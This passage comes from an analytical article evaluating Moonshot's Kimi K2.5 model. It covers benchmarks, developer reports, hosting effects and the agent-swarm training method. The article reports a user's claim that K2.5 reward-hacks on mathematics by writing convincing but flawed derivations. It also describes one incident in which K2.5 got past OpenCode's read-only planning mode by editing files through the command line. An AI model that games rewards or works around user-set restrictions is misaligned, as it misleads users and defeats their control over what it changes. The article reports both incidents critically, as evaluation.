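Mowshowitz also collected mixed results from people who keep private tests for new models. Nathan Labenz's test involved transcribing a scanned document, and Chinese models had previously done far worse on it than US ones. K2.5 matched Gemini 3 and came just short of Claude Opus 4.5. A user, Medo42, tried K2.5's thinking mode on problems that did not involve tools. Its first program on a coding test produced no results, and the corrected one was mediocre. K2.5 also did poorly on questions about an invented physics, and Medo42 judged it about a year behind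 the frontier. Mowshowitz described K2.5 as only a bit behind on a benchmark for Haskell, a programming language much less common than Python.

Labenz's result is the most interesting of these because Moonshot could not have trained on his document. Moonshot did tune K2.5 for reading documents in general, and the model topped several public tests of that skill. Its high public scores carried over to new material in at least this area.

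Mowshowitz also quoted a user called Chaitin's goose, who tried K2.5 on mathematics and called it a "master reward hacker". In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means passing the check that earns the reward without doing the intended work. If the check covers only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a model can learn to write a convincing argument with a gap in it, or to guess the answer and invent a derivation. Someone who relies on the derivation is worse off than if the model had said it could not solve the problem.

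This would be a serious fault, but the report was two sentences long and included no problems, transcripts or results from other models. Readers can't tell from it how often K2.5 did this, or whether Claude or GPT-5.2 would have done it less on the same questions. It would be fairly easy to check by giving several models the same problems, including some with no solution, and having mathematicians mark each whole argument without knowing which model wrote it.

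### Did Moonshot overfit to benchmarks?

Benchmark overfitting would explain why K2.5 did so well on public tests and so much worse on ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, though other explanations could fit the same scores. Moonshot would not have needed to cheat, because developers can see from public tests which skills will earn attention, and reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can on many of those tests. scaling01 lists overfitting among several possible reasons for the rapid rise of Chinese models on the Intelligence Index.

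Faulty hosting can distort test results. Mowshowitz says that people misconfigure open-weight models often enough to make early results hard to trust. Epoch AI had a related problem when it tested DeepSeek V3.2 through Fireworks. Fireworks was as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on public benchmarks, but so many requests failed that Epoch AI tested the model on only 100 problems and retried each one until it finished. Without retries, failed requests can make a score too low. ARC Prize marks missing outputs as incorrect, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page.

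Hosting probably doesn't explain most of the gap, however. If K2.5 had been as good as Gemini at ARC-AGI-2, hosting errors would have had to spoil about 60% of its correct answers to lower its score from 31% to 12%, and ARC Prize would probably have noticed. ARC Prize also published its results five weeks after the release, when hosts had had time to fix early mistakes. Rerunning the test on Moonshot's own servers and counting the empty or cut-off replies would show how much of the gap hosting caused.

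A small thinking budget could also lower the score. The amount of reasoning models do on these puzzles varies widely. Chollet and colleagues mention a puzzle from the first version on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Google's more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The software around the model also affects the score. A harness from the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its solutions, raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. That 23-point gain is larger than the gap between K2.5 and Gemini.

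K2.5 does not seem to have been short of tokens, though. At Moonshot's list price of $3.00 per million output tokens, $0.28 buys about 93,000 tokens, or 47,000 for each of two attempts. K2.5 averaged 25,000 tokens on the competition mathematics problems in the Kimi Team's report. The estimate assumes that ARC Prize paid the list price and that sending the grids cost almost nothing. Running K2.5 at several token budgets would show whether more tokens would raise its score. There is no similar way to estimate how much K2.5 reasoned on WeirdML.

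The US models may also have had more training on ARC-AGI tasks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores with their models in 2025, so they had a reason to do well on it. Chollet and colleagues found signs of such training in Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends the grids as plain numbers and does not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. The team concluded that ARC-AGI material was well represented in the training data, but could not tell whether Google had intended this or how much it helped.

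If so, K2.5's deficit on ARC-AGI-2 may be partly due to its rivals overfitting. Later scores make this more plausible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where the model has to explore an unfamiliar interactive environment. ARC-AGI-3 is harder in several ways, so lack of practice is not the only reason for the drop. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 less than two months later.

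Because K2.5's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware could test this explanation by training a copy on the public ARC-AGI puzzles and then trying it on the hidden ones. If a little practice closed most of the gap, the original 12% would be weak evidence about K2.5's general reasoning. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the WeirdML result, because most of that test's tasks are secret and they have little in common with one another. K2.5's low score on WeirdML is therefore better evidence of a general weakness with new problems.

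Even a general weakness would not prove that Moonshot overfitted to the public benchmarks. WeirdML and SWE-bench Verified differ in the skills they require as well as in their familiarity, and K2.5 may have been good at repairing software and bad at designing machine-learning systems. Labenz's scanned document fits this reading. A proper test would change only the familiarity, using new questions of the same type and difficulty as the old ones. For SWE-bench Verified, the new questions would be software faults that programmers reported after K2.5's release, with all the models running in the same harness. If K2.5's score fell much further than Claude's and Gemini's on the new faults, overfitting would be the best explanation.

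## Hands-on reports from developers and other users

Developers and other users began posting their experiences with K2.5 on release day. Most tried it on their own work, which Moonshot is unlikely to have trained it on, and they noticed faults that a single test score does not show. But their posts cannot show how often K2.5 failed, because few people said how many tasks they had tried, and fewer published their prompts or the resulting code. People are also more likely to post when they are delighted or annoyed.

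### Praise and complaints about coding

Many of the detailed reports come from *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, a thread started on 30 January 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The user rubslopes had switched between K2.5 and Claude Opus for several days and put them "on the same level" for CRUD web apps, which mainly create, read, update and delete database records, as a booking system does. Another user, zeroxfe, ran K2.5 through Moonshot's API in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It quickly finished some complex tasks that GLM-4.7 had failed at, and zeroxfe was "almost hesitant" to call it as good as Opus.

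A third user, viraptor, deleted parts of a program and had K2.5 rewrite them, using the program's tests as a guide. K2.5 seemed close to Opus at this, while the Chinese model MiniMax M2.1 seemed to fall between Anthropic's smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet.

The most quoted verdict came from the developer Jiayuan Zhang, who spent a day using K2.5 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Mowshowitz reported that Zhang wrote it could do almost 90% of what Claude Opus 4.5 could do, mostly in coding. The figure was an impression, and Zhang could not name the missing 10% and had not yet looked closely at the quality of the code. Moonshot's product account still used the remark in advertising and added that K2.5 was seven times cheaper, a number that seems to come from Zhang's comparison of a $30 monthly subscription with a $200 one.

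Eleanor Berger at first found K2.5 surprisingly capable but less polished than the best proprietary models. The next day, after spending a day on coding and agent tasks, she called that comment "too muted" and said she would have been "absolutely fine" with K2.5 as her only model. Its tool calling impressed her most. Her opinion improved with use, so she was not just reacting to a good first demonstration, but one day is too short to find out whether the code it writes is easy to maintain.

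A Hacker News user called extr asked K2.5 to modify an existing business service written in TypeScript, working from nearly complete specifications. K2.5 repeatedly had to go back and fix type errors and broken tests, while Opus 4.5 made almost no mistakes. When extr gave K2.5's code to Opus and said only that it looked sloppy, Opus quickly cleaned it up.

Another user, eknkc, liked K2.5 but found that it invented a problem in a code review, recommending that a method be made static (usable without first creating an object) when it already was. Another time, eknkc had put OpenCode into its read-only planning mode, but K2.5 wrote a plan and then started to carry it out. OpenCode blocked its editing tools and returned error messages explaining why, so K2.5 used the command line to change the files. The code was acceptable and eknkc let it continue. For anyone running an agent on important files,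 this is a worse fault than a bug, because K2.5 worked around a restriction that the user had set. It was a single incident, and nobody in the thread tried to reproduce it.

Users often complained about long first drafts. Typebulb found both the reasoning and the code verbose. K2.5 could simplify its code when asked, but Opus and Gemini got the same task right the first time. K2.5 also needed a second attempt on Medo42's coding test. A user called k tried K2.5 in OpenCode and thought it was not much better than "maybe sonnet 4", an Anthropic model from May 2025. Zeroxfe had praised K2.5 in the same harness, so the harness alone does not explain why their opinions differed.

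The angel investor who writes the blog Tremendous gave K2.5 its harshest review after trying it on three everyday tasks. It earned a C for recommending AI tools, because most of its suggestions were obvious. It got an F for researching a start-up, a task the investor abandoned after about 20 minutes, and another F for finding a cheap parka, where it reported a price of $210 for a coat that cost $400. The investor gave it a D overall and considered it worse than the older K2. The wrong price is a clear error, but three requests are weak evidence about K2.5 in general, and none of them tested its programming.

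### Composio's comparison with Opus

The most detailed side-by-side test is *Kimi K2.5 vs. Opus 4.5* (2026) by Shrijal, published on 9 February by Composio, which sells software that connects AI agents to other applications. One of the test's two tasks used Composio's product, but the company sells neither model, so it had no obvious reason to favour either.

For the first task, each model had to build a web application resembling Google Earth, with a globe that users could rotate and zoom, a search function, several map layers and saved places. Both models started from the same empty project and prompt. K2.5's first draft had most of the features, but the globe stopped working when the user switched to certain map layers. Opus's first draft crashed because of a software library the model had chosen. Both applications worked after repairs and looked very similar.

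For the second task, the models had to add user accounts to the globe application and connect it to PostHog, a service that records what users do. The application then had to show each active user's approximate location on the globe. K2.5 first tried to run server software in the browser. After it fixed that, its login system was so flawed that Shrijal told it to build a simpler one. Further repairs made the globe disappear, and Shrijal gave up. Everything worked in Opus's version.

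| | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Globe: first draft | 29 min | 23 min |
| Globe: repairs | 9 min 43 s | about 7 min |
| Globe: result | Worked | Worked |
| Accounts and locations: first draft | 18 min | about 40 min |
| Accounts and locations: repairs | about 6 min | none |
| Accounts and locations: result | Failed | Worked |
| Accounts and locations: output tokens | 24,300 | 21,600 |
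| Accounts and locations: cost of output | about $0.06 | about $0.54 |

Shrijal calculated the cost only for Opus. The six cents for K2.5 is based on the article's quoted price of $2.50 per million output tokens, and neither figure includes input tokens. K2.5 cost about a ninth as much as Opus, but the difference was only 48 cents, or about half a minute's pay for a programmer earning $60 an hour. Shrijal preferred Opus for real projects and recommended K2.5 to people who cared mainly about cost.

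The length of K2.5's code fits the complaints about its verbosity. On the second task, it added 1,881 lines of code, nearly three times Opus's 654, but did not produce a working application.

Shrijal judged each model on the best of three runs, which reduces the effect of bad luck but doesn't show how reliable the model is. A model that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of succeeding at least once in three runs. K2.5's failure is therefore more informative than Opus's success, if K2.5's other two runs were no better than the one in the article.

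The article also contains careless mistakes. Its opening summary swaps the names of the two models, and it refers to Opus as both 4.5 and 4.6. It gives two times for Opus's repairs to the globe, one of which is the same as K2.5's. The descriptions of the individual runs are consistent about which model failed, so the main result still holds, but readers cannot be sure which version of Opus won.

### The effect of the harness

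Shrijal ran both models in Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for its own models. This may have put K2.5 at a disadvantage. Harnesses use different tool names and request formats, and a model tends to do best with the ones it used in training. In thinking mode, the harness must also send K2.5's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request.

In the thread vinhnx started, behnamoh wrote that K2.5 worked best in Kimi CLI, Moonshot's command-line agent, also offered as Kimi Code. Zeroxfe had tried K2.5 in Claude Code through a proxy, a program that translates between two APIs, and found that it "failed in too many places". Another user estimated that OpenCode made about ten requests where Kimi CLI needed two or three. But a user who ran Kimi CLI for hours at a time found that it used more and more memory and slowed down, and eventually switched to something else.

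Reports on K2.5 in OpenCode varied, perhaps partly because the software changed during the first week. Timwheeler saw K2.5 "bumbling around" on tasks that Claude handled easily. Another user replied that an update released the previous day had greatly improved K2.5's performance.

In *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, an earlier Hacker News thread, pokot0 argued that differences in coding tools and tasks affect results more than the small benchmark differences between models. That is plausible for SWE-bench Verified, where K2.5 scored 4 points below Claude. It is a less convincing explanation for K2.5's result on Composio's second task, because K2.5 had completed the first task with the same coding tool.

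Cursor, which makes a code editor, later built its Composer 2.5 model on K2.5 and fitted the model and harness more closely to each other. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Cursor changed both the model and the harness, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

### The effect of the host

K2.5's answers also depended on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), Moonshot reported that wrong settings of this kind had caused many of the poor benchmark scores users had complained about since K2 Thinking. Moonshot's own API therefore fixes the temperature at 1.0 in thinking mode. Users running the model elsewhere could lower it, perhaps to get more predictable code, but they would then not be running the model as Moonshot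 had tested it.

Wrong settings were only part of the problem. Moonshot also found a "stark contrast" between its own API and another company's on one benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread, though it did not publish their size in its account. Moonshot benefits when people blame the host for a bad result, but others described similar problems. In *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, published by the vLLM project, an engineer tried to match Moonshot's nearly perfect tool calling with the older K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and had to debug the software to do so.

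The most serious report about K2.5 concerns Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock. In the Hacker News thread *Kimi vendor verifier*, from April 2026, foundry27 wrote that 20% to 30% of attempted tool calls by K2 and K2.5 on Bedrock silently ended the conversation. An agent makes many tool calls, so even the lower figure would be disastrous. If each call had a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, a task with ten calls would run to the end only

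0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11% of the time. At 30% this falls to about 3%. Someone who tried K2.5 there could easily conclude that the model was incapable of working as an agent. Foundry27 did not explain how the percentages were measured, so they are a reason to check the host and not an established failure rate.

Other people in that thread suspected hosts of quantizing models (storing the parameters with fewer bits to save memory) without telling customers. The operator of Glama, a service that routes requests to different hosts, had removed all outside hosts for this reason. K2.5 is especially prone to losing quality if quantized further because Moonshot already stores most of its parameters at only 4 bits.

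Moonshot's verification tool, released with K2.6 in April 2026, runs six checks on a host. One is a mathematics exam with long answers, because some errors in a host's memory management and quantization do not show up in short ones. Another tests whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format. All six take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to run them.

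Faults in the harness or the host generally make a model look worse than it is, so they can explain some of the complaints about K2.5 but not the praise. The favourable reports are therefore a better guide to what the model could do when everything worked, while the unfavourable ones better show what a customer might get. Either kind of fault could have affected Composio's test, which ran K2.5 in Claude Code and on another company's servers, Ollama Cloud. Shrijal suspected that the host made K2.5 slow but did not repeat the test on a different one.

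### Where K2.5 did well

The type of task explains much of the remaining disagreement. Users were happiest when K2.5 built something new and fairly conventional, or when it could check its work with tests, as with CRUD applications, Composio's globe and viraptor's deleted code. K2.5 did worse when it had to change an existing system without breaking anything, as in extr's business service and Composio's second task. It also did badly when it had to be right without tools, as Medo42 required.

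K2.5's tendency to write long first drafts with a few errors would produce this pattern. The errors do little harm if they are visible and the model can fix them one at a time. In a larger system, extra code creates more places where a repair can break something else, as happened with Composio's globe. The pattern also fits K2.5's fifth place for new web applications in Code Arena and its much weaker result on WeirdML.

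Some reports don't fit this pattern. One user tests models by having them write a pomodoro timer, a small web application for dividing work into timed intervals, in the programming language Go. The user said Gemini 3 Pro had "nailed it", while K2.5's version had more features but some bugs, even though the task was new and simple. Another user, vuldin, used K2.5 with Kimi CLI for a few days, apparently not just for easy work. K2.5 handled everything, and vuldin cancelled a Claude Code subscription.

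Users' opinions also depended on which models they compared K2.5 with. Several of the most enthusiastic users compared it with GLM-4.7 or other open-weight models, which it clearly outperformed, while many of the disappointed ones compared it with Opus. Both groups' reports could therefore be accurate.

These reports are too few to settle the question. A better test would give the same developers both kinds of task in one harness, hide the models' names and count the repairs. A commenter on vinhnx's thread, moffkalast, suggested a simpler approach of letting 30 people try every model for a week and checking a month later which ones they still used.

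### Images and web design

Among tasks involving images, K2.5 impressed people most when it had to reproduce or design something visual. A user, 0xSero, got a web design from it that suited their brand better than anything from Opus or GPT, though it had some bugs. Moonshot's product account showed K2.5 copying a website from a screen recording, including its animations and responses to clicks, after a one-sentence request. Moonshot chose that example, so it shows only that K2.5 could do this at least once.

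On release day, Willison gave K2.5 his usual test of drawing a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format made up of written instructions. The model has to work out where the shapes belong without seeing the picture. It drew the pelican well, but the bicycle's frame was questionable and the pedals were not attached to it. Willison also asked K2.5 to plan how ten coding agents could build a file-upload plugin. It produced ten realistic tasks and identified the dependencies between them, but he did not have agents carry out the plan.

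Opinions on K2.5's understanding of images were more divided. The model had matched Gemini 3 on Nathan Labenz's scanned document, but Medo42 thought its vision was "nowhere near Gemini 3". A commenter called Jackson__ agreed with Medo42, writing that K2.5 might lead on standard vision benchmarks but was far behind Gemini 3 Pro on tasks that require a real understanding of the image, such as those in the BabyVision test.

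These judgements are compatible because transcribing a document depends mostly on recognizing characters and layout, while following a line through a tangle or spotting the odd shape out requires other skills. There was therefore more reason to use K2.5 for digitizing old letters than for interpreting unfamiliar diagrams.

### Creative writing

Moonshot's earlier models had a reputation for good and unusual prose. Mowshowitz noted that K2.5 again did well on the long-form creative writing test of EQ-Bench, a group of benchmarks in which a language model grades the texts. That kind of grading is a weak guide to literary quality. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, examined EQ-Bench's separate ranking for shorter creative writing and found that the automatic grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, when a coin toss between two texts would agree about half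 the time. The grader seemed to give higher scores to metaphor-heavy texts that the writers found unreadable.

Surge AI's ranking uses more than 5,000 blind comparisons by professional writers and other experts. In one published example, the judge found the start of K2.5's story confusing but called the writing "quite creative and original" and found the competing story predictable. One comparison cannot support a ranking, but it shows that an experienced reader could prefer K2.5's fiction for its originality.

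Some users thought K2.5 had lost what made K2 distinctive. One of them, unleaded, posted both models' answers to the same question and found that K2.5 talked more like ChatGPT or Gemini. Logicprog described K2 as blunt and straightforward and complained that K2.5 had "a much stronger slop vibe", slop meaning generic machine-written text. Logicprog also called K2.5 outstanding at following instructions and staying on task.

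Others disagreed. Orbital-decay replied to unleaded that K2's answer had already followed a standard GPT pattern. Syndacks found K2.5 much stronger on voice and emotional grounding, but knew no way to measure this except human judgement. A programmer who used K2.5 and Opus in parallel to draft software plans thought Opus was sharper on technical points and K2.5 was better at writing explanations.

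NC-Bench's *"Not X but Y" pattern overuse* test measures how well models writing fiction avoid a stock sentence form that denies one thing to assert another. K2.5 scored 59.6%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.2 and 88.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. This supports the complaint about generic phrasing, although a text that avoids the construction can still be dull.

Moonshot may have given up some of K2's character for reliability. A user called viemccoy had valued K2 for its unusual responses, which "often meant worse tool calling but better writing". K2.5's users praised its tool calling but disagreed about its prose. This would make sense if training K2.5 for agent work had made its answers more uniform, but Moonshot has not confirmed that. K2's admirers may simply have noticed the change more than new users did.

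### Labonne's assessment after two weeks

By mid-February, after people had spent some time using K2.5, some of the early excitement had faded. In *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?*, the machine-learning engineer Maxime Labonne (2026) concluded that the model was "legitimately strong" at coding, especially at building user interfaces and turning images into code. He also reported that developers had built complete projects with it for about an eighth of what Opus would have cost.

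Labonne found that sceptical reviewers repeatedly complained that K2.5's first drafts of code were too long and complicated, though it simplified them on request. He considered this verbosity its main problem, partly because of the cost of the extra tokens. He also rated its creative writing and personality clearly below Opus's.

Labonne relied largely on other people's reports, including Labenz's document test, and his description of the typical first draft closely resembles typebulb's. His article is therefore more a useful selection of the early evidence than independent confirmation of it. He advised readers to try several models on their own work.

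He also called K2.5 the first open-weight model whose vision felt "genuinely competitive". But Alibaba's new open-weight model, Qwen3.5, did about as well on MathVista, a test of mathematical problems with images, scoring 90.3% to K2.5's 90.1%.

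## The agent swarm in Moonshot's tests and in users' hands

Most of K2.5's early users ran it as a single agent. Even Eleanor Berger, who would have been happy with it as her only model, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quoted that she had not tried the agent swarm. Yet the swarm was the most novel part of the release. Programmers were already splitting work among several agents, in Anthropic's Claude Code for example, but usually with a general-purpose model and extra instructions. Moonshot trained K2.5 specifically to split up tasks, and Labonne knew of no earlier open-weight model with such training.

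The orchestrator has the same search, browsing and programming tools as an ordinary K2.5 agent. It also has a tool for creating a subagent, with a name and written instructions about its role, and another for assigning the subagent a task. Many subagents can work at once, each with its own context window, and each sends back a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator receives these messages but not the pages the subagents read, so its own window fills slowly even if the swarm reads far more than would fit in it.

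### Training the orchestrator

Moonshot calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. It trains only the orchestrator, while the subagents run on frozen copies of the model from earlier in training.

The Kimi Team froze the subagents because the result of a task is weak evidence of which agent deserves the credit. If a swarm gives a wrong answer, one subagent may have misread a page, or the orchestrator may have given it poor instructions. Training every agent on the final result would reward careless subagents in successful swarms and penalize careful ones in failed swarms. With the subagents frozen, the orchestrator can treat their reports like the output of any other tool and learn to make the best use of subagents whose ability does not change. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small models as subagents and moved to larger ones later.

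The training tasks included searching many independent sources, reading long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel, but a single agent would have struggled to finish within the step limit.

The reward for an attempt has three terms:

r_PARL = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the swarm did the task as a whole. The other two terms are temporary aids, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂.

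The r_parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. It is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An untrained orchestrator is likely to delegate badly, and if bad delegation only lowered its score, it could learn to stop delegating before it became good at it.

Rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents can lead to the opposite fault, "spurious parallelism", in which it creates many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The second term, r_finish, counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. An orchestrator could still exploit both terms by assigning trivial subtasks that always succeed. Moonshot therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, after which delegation increased the reward only if it improved the result.

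*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator. It also notes that Moonshot's account lacks the details needed to reproduce the training.

### Critical steps

Moonshot limited the swarm's time by counting critical steps instead of all steps. The work proceeds in stages, and

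critical steps = sum over all stages of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose a task consists of 100 searches of ten steps each. A single agent needs 1,000 steps. A swarm of 100 subagents needs one step to delegate, ten to search and one to merge the results, which makes 12 critical steps. If one search takes 40 steps, the count rises to 42, even though the other 99 subagents finish their searches in ten. The orchestrator could lower the count by splitting the slow search, but not by adding subagents elsewhere.

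The total work hardly changes. In the first case the swarm takes 1,002 steps, two more than the single agent, and every step costs money. Counting critical steps also gives the orchestrator no incentive to limit the total work, because 100 subagents working in parallel for ten steps count the same as one subagent working for ten steps.

### Moonshot's results

The Kimi Team tested the swarm on BrowseComp, WideSearch and a benchmark of its own. WideSearch requires a model to collect many pieces of information. It is scored by item-level F1, which combines the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries that the model found. For example, if the full answer has 100 entries and a model gives 90, of which 72 are correct, those shares are 80% and 72%, and the F1 score is about 76%.

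| Test | K2.5, single agent | K2.5, single agent with context management | K2.5, agent swarm | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 37.0 | 77.9 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 | 76.2 | – |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | – | 58.3 | 45.8 | – |

Moonshot emphasized that the swarm raised the BrowseComp score by 17.8 points, from 60.6% to 78.4%. That comparison exaggerates the swarm's contribution, because the swarm could keep searching for longer than one context window allows, and the single agent that scored 60.6% could not. When the single agent was allowed to clear its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, so the remaining 3.5 points are the best available measure of the swarm's own effect. Moonshot ran BrowseComp only once in each setting, so some of the 3.5 points may be luck.

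More searching could also explain part of the gain. On BrowseComp the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps, and each subagent up to 100. The Kimi Team reported that the swarm beat the history-clearing agent with far fewer critical steps, so it was faster, but it may well have done more work in total. A fairer test would give both the same token budget.

The 6.3-point gain on WideSearch is more reliable in one respect, since Moonshot averaged four runs. The gain moved K2.5 from behind Claude to ahead of it. But the single agent again had no context management, and Moonshot did not report a single-agent score with it. On Moonshot's in-house benchmark, the gain was 16.7 points on jobs such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words. Moonshot designed these tasks to reward splitting the work, and outsiders cannot run them.

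None of these comparisons separates the effect of PARL training from the effect of using subagents, so an orchestrator without that training might have gained nearly as much. To separate the two, Moonshot would have had to give the same two tools to a version of K2.5 without PARL, or to Claude.

Other open-weight models soon matched or came close to the swarm's BrowseComp score without a swarm. Labonne listed 78.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which cleared its history the same way K2.5 did, and 76.3% for MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3.5's score shows that a developer could get the same result by improving a single agent. Both models were newer than K2.5, however, so their scores do not prove that the swarm was useless to K2.5.

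### How much faster?

Speed is the stronger argument for the swarm. The Kimi Team measured how long K2.5 took to reach a given score on WideSearch. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's rose from about 0.6 to 1.6 times that value. The swarm was 3 times as fast at the 30% target and 4.5 times as fast at 70%. The Kimi Team called the swarm's time nearly constant, although it more than doubled.

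A factor of 4.5 is modest for a system that can run 100 subagents. In the example of the 100 searches, critical steps fell by a factor of 83. Real tasks gain less from running in parallel because some searches depend on the results of others and the whole swarm has to wait for the slowest one.

It is also unclear how directly Moonshot measured the time. Its technical report presents the factors of 3 to 4.5 as savings in execution time, while its announcement presents them as savings in critical steps that translate into "up to" 4.5 times less waiting. A step can take a second or a minute, depending on the website and how busy the servers are, so the saving in time may differ from the saving in steps. The announcement also mentions an 80% cut in running time. That would make the swarm five times as fast, but the figure may be rounded up from 78%, which is the cut that a factor of 4.5 gives.

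For K2.6, Moonshot raised the limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for K2.6, still gives the range of 3 to 4.5.

### What the open weights include

In the Hacker News thread about the release, several people asked whether the swarm was part of the model or of Moonshot's service. It depends on both. The model writes the request for a subagent, but a harness has to start it, run it alongside the others and pass its message back.

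Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* explains that the weights contain the learned skill of dividing and delegating work, while the software that runs the subagents is part of Moonshot's hosted product. A commenter in the thread, mccoyb, had looked through the harness and found only a tool called Task. Someone who downloaded K2.5, or used it through an ordinary API, therefore got a model trained to direct subagents without the software to run them.

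At launch, Moonshot offered the complete system as a beta on Kimi.com, with free credits for subscribers to its more expensive plans. It also published the definitions of the two extra tools and the orchestrator's instructions, which programmers can use as a starting point for building their own. Doubleword built a version that works with different models and uses K2.6 by default. Versions like this may perform better or worse than Moonshot's, since performance also depends on the search engine and how failed subagents are handled.

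This arrangement is partly why there is so little outside evidence about the swarm. Artificial Analysis and the other testers ran K2.5 as a single model or agent, and Labonne noted that rankings like theirs do not properly account for the swarm. The swarm's reputation was based on Moonshot's figures and a few trials by subscribers.

### Users' trials

Sergey Alexashenko ran the most informative trial, asking the swarm to compile a spreadsheet. He wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, that it seemed to get about 800 cells right, but in "a horrible format". The orchestrator had divided the table by rows, and each subagent had defined the columns slightly differently. He also found it practically impossible to get the swarm to edit the table afterwards.

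Inconsistent columns are a serious fault in a spreadsheet because they make comparisons between rows wrong, even when each cell is defensible. If one subagent counts a company's contractors as employees and another does not, sorting the companies by size gives a false order. Subagents could not talk to each other to agree on a definition, though Moonshot listed direct communication between them as a future improvement in its post *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*. The user, or the orchestrator in its assignments, could have avoided the problem by defining each column. Mowshowitz commented that agents are fickle with spreadsheets and that the fault often seems to lie in the prompt.

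The trouble with edits may have a related cause. The orchestrator receives only the subagents' final messages, so it may have no record of where a figure came from or what a subagent rejected. To change a column's definition, it would have to rerun subagents for every row.

Simon Smith was much happier with the swarm. After trying it, he wrote that "the benchmarks don't lie" and that he could not understand how Moonshot had produced something so powerful and easy to use before the big US companies. He did not say what he had asked it to do, so his post is evidence of little more than a good experience.

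*Introduction to Kimi k2.5*, a weaker source from algieg, includes undated notes on a tester who asked the swarm for a report on the most widely used AI models. The swarm produced a well-formatted PDF in about ten and a half minutes, but some of the data was outdated or invented, although the task called for current information. Adding subagents does not prevent this kind of error unless one of them checks the others' work.

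After two weeks, Labonne summed up the swarm as impressive when it worked. He mentioned users who had successfully researched many topics in parallel, and the problems with edits and column definitions. His account of those problems closely matches Alexashenko's post and probably refers to the same spreadsheet.

Willison asked K2.5 for exactly ten coding tasks for parallel agents, but he used an ordinary chat page, so the request did not test the swarm. Because the prompt set the number of tasks, the model did not have to judge whether or how far to split the work, which is a large part of what PARL was supposed to teach. Willison gave the same prompt to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and published their plans for comparison, but did not rank them.

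### Moonshot's own examples

Moonshot demonstrated the swarm on tasks that suit it well because they split into nearly independent parts, where a mistake in one does not affect the others. In one demonstration, the orchestrator created 100 subagents to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. In another, subagents collected more than 200 essays by the investor Paul Graham and sorted them into six folders.

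According to the announcement, the swarm needed no predefined workflow, but it had some help in one published example. The Kimi Team gave K2.5 32 videos, 24 hours in all, of someone playing the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator assigned a subagent to each video because, according to its written reasoning, an instruction file required parallel subagents for videos of 25 MB or more. The file had thus mostly determined how to divide the work, though K2.5 still had to write the assignments and combine the results.

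Moonshot also recommended the swarm for gathering different opinions, such as having a sceptical investor, a product manager and an ethicist review a business plan. It argued that independent agents avoid groupthink. The agents' independence is limited, however, because they all run on versions of the same model. If 20 independent reviewers each had a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one would notice it would be about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰). If the reviewers always either all noticed the flaw or all missed it, the chance would stay at 20%. Assigning different roles may direct the subagents to different parts of the plan, but it does not give them knowledge that the model lacks.

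Labonne thought the most important open question was whether the training would help with ordinary work or mainly with research that splits easily into separate parts. Nearly all the successful examples are research of that kind. Changing an existing program is a harder case, because two subagents may edit the same file or make incompatible assumptions about it.

### The cost of 1,500 tool calls

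In the same Hacker News thread, storystarling described 1,500 tool calls per task as "a nightmare for unit economics", saying that even a few dozen steps made it hard to earn a profit on their own products. Zozbot234 replied that a tool call is any elementary interaction with an outside system and doesn't have to involve a paid service. Storystarling answered that the model would still have to run 1,500 times. Darrinm pointed out that a model can request many tool calls in a single run.

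Darrinm's reply weakens the objection, and 1,500 was Moonshot's upper limit, not a typical number. But the model still has to process every result that comes back, and the user pays for those tokens.

The division into subagents can save money here, because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose 100 subagents make 15 calls each, one per step, and every call adds 1,000 tokens. Each subagent then reads

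1,000 + 2,000 + … + 15,000 = 120,000 tokens

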